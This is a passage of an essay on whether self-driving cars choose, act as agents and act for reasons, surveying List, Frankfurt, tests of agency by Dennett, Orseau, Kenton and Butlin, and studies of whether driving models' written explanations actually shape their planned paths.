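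Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a deterministic program. List answers that what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose the car's computer could be in either of two exact states, s₁ and s₂, which differ only in the brightness of a few pixels. From s₁ the car always pulls out, and from s₂ it always follows the cyclist. But when we explain the car's driving, we describe both as the same state M, in which there is a cyclist ahead and the next lane is clear. Given only M, the car may do either. The system can therefore be indeterministic at the level of its decisions even though its circuits are deterministic.

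This is correct, but it makes alternatives very common. Given only that someone has tossed a coin, it may land either way, even if its exact spin settles which. The coin isn't choosing, and List can exclude it because nobody needs to treat a coin as an agent to explain how it lands. His account therefore relies mainly on the condition of intentional agency to distinguish choices from other outcomes that could have gone differently.

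That condition also excludes Solver. List discusses a chess computer that scores every legal move and takes the one with the highest score. We can describe this machine as choosing between moves, or equally well as mapping each position on the board to the next, with no mention of options. List thinks we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives. The chess computer and the thermostat fail this test. Solver also fails, since √(8/2) is enough to explain its answer.

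A self-driving car falls somewhere between the chess computer and the driver. List mentions the question of why a car failed to stop at a junction, which seems to call for an answer about the car's options and goals. But investigators explained the Tempe crash quite well by describing what Uber's software predicted and which rules its engineers had written, without supposing that the car had chosen anything. A large learned network is harder to explain in this way. List allows that a system could have free will if it were so complex that only an explanation in terms of choice was practical, but does not claim that any current system does.

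List argues that our need for an explanation is evidence of a capacity and does not create it, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On this view, a machine doesn't gain free will just by becoming harder to understand. But the evidence is weak if engineers haven't found a simpler explanation yet.

Another worry is that a self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination. List compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is real but dormant for part of the year.

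### Martela's working examples

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further and argues that some present systems do qualify. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he applies List's conditions to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that we can explain what they do only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions, which he calls functional free will. He does not claim that either system is conscious or has "physical free will", in which intentions alter physical chains of causes. List dislikes this contrast because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind, whereas he holds that free will was never a physical property.

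Martela's evidence is thin because one of the two agents is fictional, and its behaviour was written to suit the story. Voyager is a better case because it sets its own goals and revises its plans in response to what happens in the game. A robotaxi has less freedom to set its own goals because its passenger chooses the destination, although it works out for itself whether to wait behind a cyclist.

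Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* includes self-driving cars among the systems to which moral responsibility may shift from the developer. Martela was more modest when he told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that we can blame a drone much as we blame a dog that attacks a child, but that the developer, like the dog's owner, still has the main responsibility. Blaming a dog is mostly a way of training it and doesn't require the dog to make commitments, so Keshet could accept most of the comparison.

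List and Martela both regard free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. In List's view, great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack moral cognition. Keshet uses "free will" for the whole kind of agency that responsibility needs, so a car could have free will in List's sense but not in Keshet's. List and Keshet's real disagreement is about whether a good explanation that mentions beliefs is evidence that the beliefs are real. List thinks it is, while Keshet thinks it may only show that talking about beliefs is convenient.

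### A veto that never happens

People often excuse themselves by saying they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects such excuses to the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in a paper that philosophers still debate.

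In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) begins with cases involving threats. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts only out of fear, he isn't responsible for the act. If he instead acts entirely on his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat if he had decided differently. A critic can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

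To meet this objection, Frankfurt adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide for it, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides on his own to perform the action, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if it is the sole reason he acted.

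Frankfurt notes that a programmed machine could take Black's place. Waymo's cars have something similar, a validation layer that checks each trajectory. Suppose the road is so narrow that the layer would reject every path except staying behind the cyclist, but the planner proposes staying behind him anyway. The car could not have passed, but the layer played no part in the proposal. If staying behind would have been a choice without the layer, it is still a choice with it. So the fact that the layer would have overruled any other path doesn't by itself show that the car makes no choices.

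Unlike Black, who steps in before Jones decides and changes the decision itself, the layer blocks a proposal only after the planner has made it. So the planner could still have proposed squeezing past, even though the car could not have done it.

Critics of Frankfurt say that Jones also keeps a "flicker of freedom", because he could at least have given the sign that would have triggered Black. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt responds that such a sign is at most a precursor of a decision and has no moral significance of its own. This response doesn't work for the planner, because its proposal is what might count as a choice. To match Frankfurt's case more closely, engineers would have to detect a bad proposal forming inside the network and change the network's activity before the proposal was complete.

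Other critics question the story itself. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that, given what we mean by acting, nothing could cause an agent to perform an action he cannot avoid performing. If she is right, Black might produce the movements he wants, but they would not be Jones's action. List also keeps the requirement of alternatives. Martin Luther allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", but List thinks he could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values.

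Even if Frankfurt's cases succeed, they may not defeat the objection from determinism. John Martin Fischer argues in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that someone can accept Frankfurt's point and still think determinism rules out responsibility. Black contributes nothing to what Jones does, but if determinism is true, earlier causes actually produce Jones's decision, just as the planner's weights and inputs produce its path.

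The engineer can build a version of Frankfurt's case in her spreadsheet. She tells Solver to keep the gap between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and it returns 2 metres, as it did without the limits. The limits ruled out almost every other answer but made no difference to this one. Nobody would hold Solver responsible for the gap. Jones is responsible because he decided for reasons of his own, which Frankfurt stipulates in the story. Adding limits that don't affect the result does not give a machine reasons of its own.

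### Two senses of choosing

A planner like the one in the cyclist example chooses in a weak sense. It compares courses that the car itself could take, using states that can be false about the road, and the result controls where the car goes. Solver doesn't meet this standard on the engineer's desk, because its options are courses of action only because her headings label them that way, and its result doesn't control anything. If she connected it to a camera and a steering motor, it would become a small planner. NVIDIA's network steered a real car, but it doesn't meet the standard either, because it produced one command from each image without comparing alternatives.

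Choosing in this sense requires less than having free will in List's sense. A chess computer with an arm to move its pieces would probably count as choosing, even if nobody needed to treat it as an agent to explain its moves.

A chooser is responsible only if it can recognise something as a reason for or against a path and regard the path it takes as its own doing. *Against Coercion* describes agency as a spectrum, and List also thinks free will may come in degrees, so there may be no sharp line between the two senses. But a planner doesn't get closer to the stronger sense just by comparing more paths. The driver who squeezed past the cyclist on her way to work probably considered two options at most. She was to blame because she could see that he might fall and still put twenty seconds of her own time first.

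## Acting: what makes a system an agent at all

A self-driving car selects a path around a cyclist and then follows it. Calling this an action implies that the car is an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for agency, and the same machine can pass some and fail others.

Five systems show where the tests for agency disagree: the engineer's spreadsheet regression, the same regression wired to a camera and a steering motor, a thermostat, a driving policy whose weights no longer change, and the process that trained that policy. A mouse or perhaps a bacterium can pass these tests, so a machine could pass one and still be nothing like a moral agent.

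### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who named the intentional stance, held, roughly, that a system is an agent if it is useful to treat it as one. He pointed out that saying a lectern stands still because it wants to predicts nothing we didn't already know. Treating a chess computer as an agent is useful because a player who supposes that it wants to win can guess many of its moves, which nobody can predict by tracing currents through its circuits. List's standard for intentional agency is stricter and excludes the chess computer.

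Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of model of a system's behaviour. A device model maps inputs to outputs directly, while an agent model specifies a goal and predicts whatever would achieve it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent models as a group give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device models give to it.

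They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their device models, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle. In their agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models gave its path a probability more than 200 million times higher than the agent models did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models gave the higher probability, by a factor of over 900. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. One that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

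The wired spreadsheet is much like the triangle that follows walls. We can predict every steering angle exactly from its slope and intercept, but if we assumed only that it wants to stay in the middle of the lane, we wouldn't predict that the car will weave around a line two centimetres to the left. A thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call "the knife edge", because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees".

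Orseau and colleagues think a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it only reacts. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, but the network's goal is simply to win. A frozen driving policy probably counts as an agent for the same reason, though less clearly, because the aims of good driving are harder to state in full. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, so any verdict on a car is an extrapolation.

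*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the more basic objection that the calculation is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, so the calculation might count it as an agent. The calculation also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal is shorter to state than the choice itself.

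### Systems that keep themselves going

Biologists and philosophers who start from living things usually set stricter conditions for agency. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three. A system must define its own individuality, so that the boundary between it and its surroundings doesn't depend on an observer. It must be the source of activity in its environment, a condition called interactional asymmetry. And it must regulate that activity by norms, which on this view come from what the system needs to keep existing.

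A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, and it swims towards food, which is good for it because it would fall apart without food. The thermostat fails because a cold room is bad for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat. The wired spreadsheet moves a steering wheel, but nothing it does keeps the spreadsheet in existence. A driving policy may protect the car by avoiding crashes, but mechanics maintain the car and engineers maintain the software. The training process doesn't keep itself going either, because people start it, pay for its electricity and stop it when they like the result.

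If these conditions are right, none of the five systems is an agent, and faster computers or better driving won't change that. But the norm condition seems too narrow for people. A driver who steers into a wall to avoid a child is acting, although she risks her own survival. Defenders of this approach reply that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves and set their own norms. This change makes the conditions fit people better, but a self-sustaining habit is harder to distinguish from a stable pattern in a trained network than a bacterium is from a thermostat.

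### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some machine learning systems are agents and others are not. He starts from Dretske's view that a movement is an action if learning has put an internal state in control of it because of what the state indicates. He thinks this view is too broad. AlexNet, an early neural network for labelling photographs, meets the condition because it learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicated a panda, but it pursues no goal.

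Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning an output's usefulness for what comes later. AlexNet's training compared each answer with the correct one and took no account of which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the next situation depends partly on what the system did. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of how much total reward will follow each action a in each situation s, and after every step adjusts the estimate by some fraction of

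R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a car learns to wait behind a cyclist until it can see over a hill. Waiting earns a reward of −1 for the delay, passing safely afterwards earns 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the estimated values of both actions start at zero. If the program applies each adjustment in full, the estimates after the first encounter are −1 for waiting and 10 for passing. In the second encounter, the adjustment for waiting is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − (−1) = 9, which raises its estimate to 8. The car now waits because waiting lets it pass safely afterwards. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and thinks it makes the learner an agent.

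The wired spreadsheet fails this test even though its steering changes what its camera measures next. Butlin considers a similar case and says that even if AlexNet's answers affected the pictures it received later, its learning method could not make use of this. The thermostat fails because it never learned anything.

On his account, whether a frozen driving policy is an agent depends on how engineers trained it. NVIDIA's network, which only learned to copy human steering, is not an agent. A policy trained partly on simulated rewards, like that of Lu and colleagues, is an agent and remains one after engineers freeze it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Waymo's student networks should qualify too, because they also learned from rewards in simulation. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and says that such learners can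 reasonably be described as acting for reasons if they also use a model of their environment to search ahead.

Butlin accepts an awkward consequence of this view, which is that two cars could drive identically and only one of them be an agent. He considers a network that learns only by imitation to do everything a reinforcement learner does. He denies that this copy is an agent, because the usefulness of its actions played no part in how it learned. Someone who cares about what a car can do now will find this unconvincing, for the same reason they doubted that a random copy of Waymo's network would lack all content.

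### Reversing the steering

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. If a mechanic rewired a car so that turning the wheel left sent it right, a driver who learned of the change would try to turn the wheel the other way. A spreadsheet wired to the steering would keep applying the same formula and steer the car off the road.

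Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right to look for cheese. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left finds it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, these figures swap. A mouse that has had time to discover the change will then go left. Researchers can therefore test whether a behaviour is a decision by changing its consequences and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

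To separate goals from means, researchers then break the link between where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice but would still respond to changes in its chance of getting cheese, its position was only a means and the cheese was the goal.

On this test a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that somebody had altered to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they find that a reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights generally fails the test, while the training process passes because training in a world with reversed steering would produce a different policy.

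Imitation learning is a less clear case. If engineers retrain a network on the old recordings, they get the old policy, however the mechanic has altered the car. They would need new recordings from a person who had learned to drive the altered car, and then the person would have done the adapting.

People don't always adapt quickly either. Destin Sandlin, an American engineer who makes science videos, had a bicycle whose front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebars. He understood the change from the start but needed about eight months of practice to ride it. His habit was nearly as rigid as a frozen policy, but he knew what was wrong and decided to practise.

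Some frozen networks could pass too. A network whose inputs include the car's recent responses to the wheel might have learned to steer less when the car turns more sharply than usual. It would then adapt during a drive without any change to its weights. But it could still fail completely when the steering was reversed, if its training contained nothing like that. Whether a particular car passes therefore depends on which changes we try, and engineers could test this in a simulator.

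### Five tests on five systems

The researchers themselves reached some of the verdicts below, including the one on the thermostat in the agent-or-device test and most of those in the causal test. The rest follow from the researchers' definitions, some more clearly than others.

| Test | Spreadsheet | Wired spreadsheet | Thermostat | Frozen driving policy | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
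| Intentional stance (Dennett) | No: the formula already predicts every output | Hardly: a goal misses the weaving | Just: the goal is as simple as the rule | Yes: goals are easier to use than weights | Yes: "it will raise the score" predicts a lot |
| Individuality, asymmetry and norms (Barandiaran) | No: its boundary and purpose are the engineer's | No: steering doesn't sustain it | No: a cold room isn't bad for it | No: people maintain it | No: people start, power and stop it |
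| Learning from consequences (Butlin) | No: it learned separate answers | No: it learned from recordings, not results | No: it never learned | Yes after reinforcement learning; no after imitation alone | The policy gradually becomes an agent as it learns from rewards |
| Agent or device (Orseau) | Device: two numbers describe it | Device: the same two numbers | Too close to call | Probably agent: its goals are shorter than its weights | Too close to call: rule and goal are both short |
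| Causal test (Kenton) | No: its formula stays the same | No: it would ignore reversed steering | No, unless we include its designers | Usually no: its weights cannot change | Yes, if it learns from results |

The spreadsheet on its own fails every test for agency. Connecting it to a car changes the results very little, which is surprising because the motor and closed loop make it look like an agent. The training process does best on the tests, although hardly anyone who watches a car brake would say that the training process had acted.

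The tests give different results for the frozen policy, mainly because they concern different times. Dennett and Orseau consider how the policy behaves now, Butlin considers how it came to behave that way, and Kenton considers whether it would change. A human driver normally passes all three kinds of test, so we don't have to decide which matters in her case.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for agency in how a system processes information rather than in its behaviour, which can mislead. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have internal states but process information by fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. On this account, only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough.

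In their equation for Class I, the output is a multiple of the input plus noise, which is almost the equation of the engineer's line. The line loses no information, since she can recover the offset from the correction by subtracting 0.33 and dividing by 1.5. A frozen driving network belongs in Class II, because many different images produce the same steering angle and the rule linking image to angle never changes. Training puts a system in Class III.

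If Kagan and colleagues are right, a car with frozen weights is not an agent, however well it drives. But their classes are hard to apply. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use both names for a controller that switches fully on or off. The requirement may also be too strong. Suppose a drug prevented any lasting change in a driver's brain for an hour. She would still be driving, and if told that the steering was reversed, she would try to compensate. Kagan and colleagues could reply that her thoughts would still alter how she processed what she saw, but then some frozen networks with a memory of recent events might qualify as agents too.

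### Does agency depend on the frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why such disputes are hard to settle. It argues that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, a set of decisions about what to count. The paper takes four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that each needs such a decision.

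An agent must first have a boundary, though where it lies can depend on what the agent is doing. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. The second condition is that the system is the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues say that the formal methods for telling the difference depend on which variables the researcher puts in the model, and Kenton and colleagues admit this about their own test.

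The third condition is that the system has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. We need a further principle, such as Dennett's usefulness, to dismiss these goals as meaningless. The fourth condition is that the system adapts. A frozen driving policy steers differently when the road bends, so it adapts if any change in steering counts, but not if only changes in the rule count, because the same input always produces the same output.

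This view explains several disagreements in the table. For example, Kenton's thermostat is an agent if the boundary includes its designers, but not if it stops at the plastic case. Kagan and colleagues object that the view makes agency depend on somebody's perspective, rather than being an objective feature of the system.

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. The Uber car in Tempe was moving at about 44 mph relative to the road and was stationary relative to its operator's seat, and both speeds are matters of fact. Similarly, whether a thermostat would adapt is a question of fact once we fix the system's boundary and which changes count.

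But the comparison with speed is only partly reassuring, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules, and say they have not yet defined frames rigorously. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it, although they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it.

The choice of frame is less arbitrary when we know why we are asking. The car's speed relative to Herzberg was the one that mattered because it could hurt her. Someone who wants to predict whether a car will brake in the next second can draw the boundary around the car and ignore its training. Someone who wants to know whether anything will change after a crash has to include the engineers, because the car's frozen policy won't change by itself. The choice would be arbitrary only if two frames served the same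 purpose equally well but gave opposite answers. That may happen with thermostats, where the answer matters little.

### Goals that somebody else chose

Even if a car pursues goals, they may not be its own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives that people programmed. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They allow that a self-driving car, unlike a remote-controlled one, has basic machine autonomy because it can follow a complex program without constant human input. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, similarly says that people set these systems' "intentions" from outside, and prefers the term "automated driving".

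The usual reply is that nobody chooses their first goals. Evolution gave the bacterium its tendency to swim towards food, and a driver's parents taught her to care about strangers. Butlin develops a version of this reply. Like Millikan, he thinks a thing's history can give it a function. He thinks learning, like natural selection, can give a system standards of success, including goals, because both preserve whatever has the right effects.

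Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a gas leak that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function. A defender of the reply must therefore explain why learning from rewards is more like natural selection than like the leak. The most promising answer is that training repeatedly keeps what works and changes what doesn't, while the leak just stays where it is.

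The reply shows that a goal can come from outside and still be a system's own. A taxi driver gets her destination from her passenger, and she still drives there. But she differs from the car in two ways. She has her own reason to accept the passenger's goal, which is the fare, and she can refuse to drive to an address where she suspects someone plans a burglary. The car has no further reason of this kind, and if it refuses a destination, it is because of a limit that people set.

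Formosa and colleagues also respond to the point about upbringing by comparing AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because outsiders imposed the systems' values and the systems cannot critically revise them. This comparison supports their opponents more than it supports them, because a woman who grew up believing that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy, but she is certainly acting when she drives to work. The fact that others chose a car's goals is a good reason to deny that it governs itself, but a much weaker reason to deny that it is an agent at all.

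The contrast with the bacterium is stronger if it is based on what failure does to each system. The bacterium dies if it fails to find food, whereas a driving policy that scores badly in training gets new weights, and it is hard to say that this is bad for the policy. But this contrast is the norm condition of Barandiaran and colleagues again, which concerns what a goal is for, whoever set it.

### The car, the fleet or the company

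When a robotaxi brakes for a child, the individual car may not be what acts, because thousands of cars run the same driving software, which one company trains, monitors and can withdraw.

The software itself is the weakest candidate. Butlin says his claims concern implementations, meaning particular running systems, not algorithms. A copy of Waymo's program stored on a disk doesn't brake. The fleet as a whole is not a much better candidate. Its cars behave alike because they have the same weights, but each one responds to its own sensors, and they don't decide together what to do about a child in Santa Monica. Similarly, Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that a random collection of people cannot be morally responsible, but a group with a procedure for making decisions can.

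As Fourie recounts, the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation's organisation chart and rules combine many people's intentions into a decision by the corporation itself. Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always begin with its members, and that it has only "as if" intentions, by analogy with people. List replies that corporations really are agents, because we cannot make sense of their behaviour without treating them as pursuing goals.

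Fourie's typology sorts agents into eight combinations, by whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. An adult who signs a contract is a conventional example of an individual, human, legal agent, and a corporation that signs one is a conventional example of a collective, non-human, legal agent. Whether a corporation can also be a moral agent is contested. A self-driving car would be an individual, non-human agent, a category Fourie calls controversial in both law and morality. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the standard for moral agency.

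The typology is useful mainly because it separates the legal question from the moral one. A legislature could give a robotaxi legal duties without deciding that it was a moral agent, much as the law already does with companies. The typology can't be used to determine whether a car acts at all, because it sorts kinds of agency and provides no new test for having one.

The earlier tests suggest that which system is the agent depends on how long the act takes. In the half-second after a child appears, the car's own system perceives her and controls the brakes without an engineer's involvement, so if anything acts then, it is the car. Over several weeks, the company studies the crash, retrains the policy and sends new software to the fleet. Here it is the company, with its engineers and training process, that passes Kenton's test. The company also comes closer than the car to meeting Barandiaran's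 conditions, since it decides whom to employ and has to stay solvent to survive. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that such conditions, which don't explicitly require a system to be alive, are the ones that could show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that a human and a self-driving car can act together. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he grants the car a real but limited agency. It pursues goals within one domain, using representations of the road, and it follows rules. But people supervise and manage it, and they can stop it or take over. It also can't understand criticism of its driving or defend what it did, and Nyholm requires both for responsible agency. He therefore calls its agency collaborative rather than independent. A human starts the activity and sets its goal. He compares this to an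 adult and a child robbing a bank together on the adult's initiative, where the child does part of the robbing but the adult is in charge.

The human partner can differ from car to car. For Uber's test car in Tempe, it was the operator. A robotaxi's passenger only picks the destination, so the car's main partner is the company that monitors and updates it. The account doesn't settle who is to blame when the collaboration goes wrong, but it focuses attention on the people who set the goal and could stop the car. This partly answers Rehak, who worries that talk of a machine's agency diverts attention from the organisations responsible for the machine.

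"Collaboration" may still be too strong a word. According to Michael Bratman, whose view Fourie also summarises, people act together when their individual plans interlock. The car has no plan that involves Waymo's part in the work. Nyholm could answer that a sheepdog has no plan involving the shepherd's part either, yet still does some of the gathering when they bring in the flock. That would be a good answer if the car were an agent, as the dog plainly is.

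## Giving reasons: whether a driving model's stated reasons produce its driving

A driver slows down outside a school as the children are coming out. She knows the children are a good reason to slow down, but she slowed because she had noticed a police car. If she tells her passenger that she did it for the children, she is misstating her reason, even if everything she says about the children is true.

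In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson used this kind of difference to argue that reasons are causes. For him, a reason combines a favourable attitude, such as wanting to avoid a fine, with a belief that some act would serve it. A person can have a reason for an act, and do it, without acting for that reason. Davidson held that the reason she acts for is the one that causes the act. Many philosophers of the time thought reasons make an act intelligible without causing it. Davidson challenged them to say what else "because" could mean when someone has two good reasons and acts on only one. Some form of his view has been standard since, though it still has opponents.

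Davidson later conceded that a reason can cause a movement without the person acting for that reason. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go in order to be rid of the weight. To act for a reason, the reason has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

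Some driving systems now state reasons, so researchers can test Davidson's question. In Waymo's car, a vision-language model only sends hints to another network, but many vision-language-action (VLA) models write an explanation before outputting a trajectory. If the explanation doesn't help produce the trajectory, it may be no better than the driver's remark about the children.

### A sentence first, then a path

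NVIDIA describes one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision-language model then writes a sentence or two of reasons, for instance that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network receives this text and the processed images, and draws a path for the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text. Because the second network also has the images, it could draw a sensible path while ignoring the text.

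The model learned from explanations written by observers. NVIDIA's annotators watched the two seconds before a manoeuvre and noted what might affect it. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's action from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence connecting the action to what they had noted. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data in much the same way. The procedure didn't include asking the drivers for their reasons, so the model learned to write what a sensible observer would say about the driving.

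NVIDIA also checked whether the text matches the path. A program translates the path into simple movements, such as steering left or braking gently, and compares them with those described in the text. A match in both speed and steering scores 1, and anything else scores 0. After imitation learning, a small version of the model averaged 0.62. When NVIDIA added reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the text, the grades another model gave the text rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the matching score fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for matching raised the score to 0.85. NVIDIA reports this increase from 0.62 as a 37% gain in reasoning-action consistency.

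A match between a driving model's stated reasons and its path is weak evidence that the reasons produce the path, because both could come from the same input. For example, a passenger who can hear the satnav could announce every turn correctly without touching the wheel.

Better driving is weak evidence that a model's stated reasons produce its driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 11% of the time, against 17% for a version trained without explanations. But learning to write explanations may improve how a network processes the road in general, even if no particular explanation guides the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the action, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

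### Changing the words

A more direct test is to edit the text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Korean university KAIST, reports this test on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5.

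The researchers deleted a model's text or replaced it with dots. They also swapped the stated decision for one from another scene, had a language model rewrite it (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", say), or negated it with a fixed template. They then measured the average distance between the new path and the original, and subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused. For scale, they compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. As percentages of that camera effect, the shifts were:

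| Model | Deleted | Dots | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

ORION drove on a different set of scenes from the other three models. AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether the usual text was present than on what it meant. The meaning did matter for Alpamayo-1.5, where the three edits that changed the text's meaning moved the path by roughly half a metre, or 14 to 19% of the camera effect.

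Alpamayo-1.5's text can affect its path even though deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. When the text and the images point to the same path, the images can still produce that path after the text is deleted. Contradictory text, however, changes the path. A reason can help cause an act that would have happened anyway. In Frankfurt's story, Jones acts for his own reasons, though Black would otherwise have made him do the same thing.

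Manalu and colleagues consider even the 19% small. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and the paths for "nudge left" and "nudge right" may be only a metre apart, so a car could follow the new instruction and still score low. The measure also records how far the path moved but not in which direction, so half a metre the wrong way would count as much as half a metre the right way.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber tested whether a driving model's stated reasons affect its driving. They ran Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty street in the CARLA simulator and replaced its text at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 14.9 metres less than usual with text about a pedestrian, and 20.1 metres less with text about another car. Text that told it to accelerate made its planned path slightly longer. On another empty road, the model wrote about speed bumps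 and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four runs. When the researchers replaced that text with the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

The researchers also put an obstacle in the road while feeding the model text that described the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. When the model used its own text, the car had stopped for all of these obstacles.

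These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real video, and CARLA's computer-generated streets may weaken its vision enough to give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the sizes upper bounds but expect the effects to go in the same direction on real roads. Their version of Alpamayo-R1 responded three to five times less strongly.

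ORION, which was trained on CARLA, responded to words more strangely. Inserting one of its own texts throughout a run shortened its planned path by 44 centimetres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 43 centimetres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 85. So the text caused braking regardless of its meaning. This is close to Davidson's climber, whose thought loosened his grip without being his reason for letting go.

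### When words and path agree anyway

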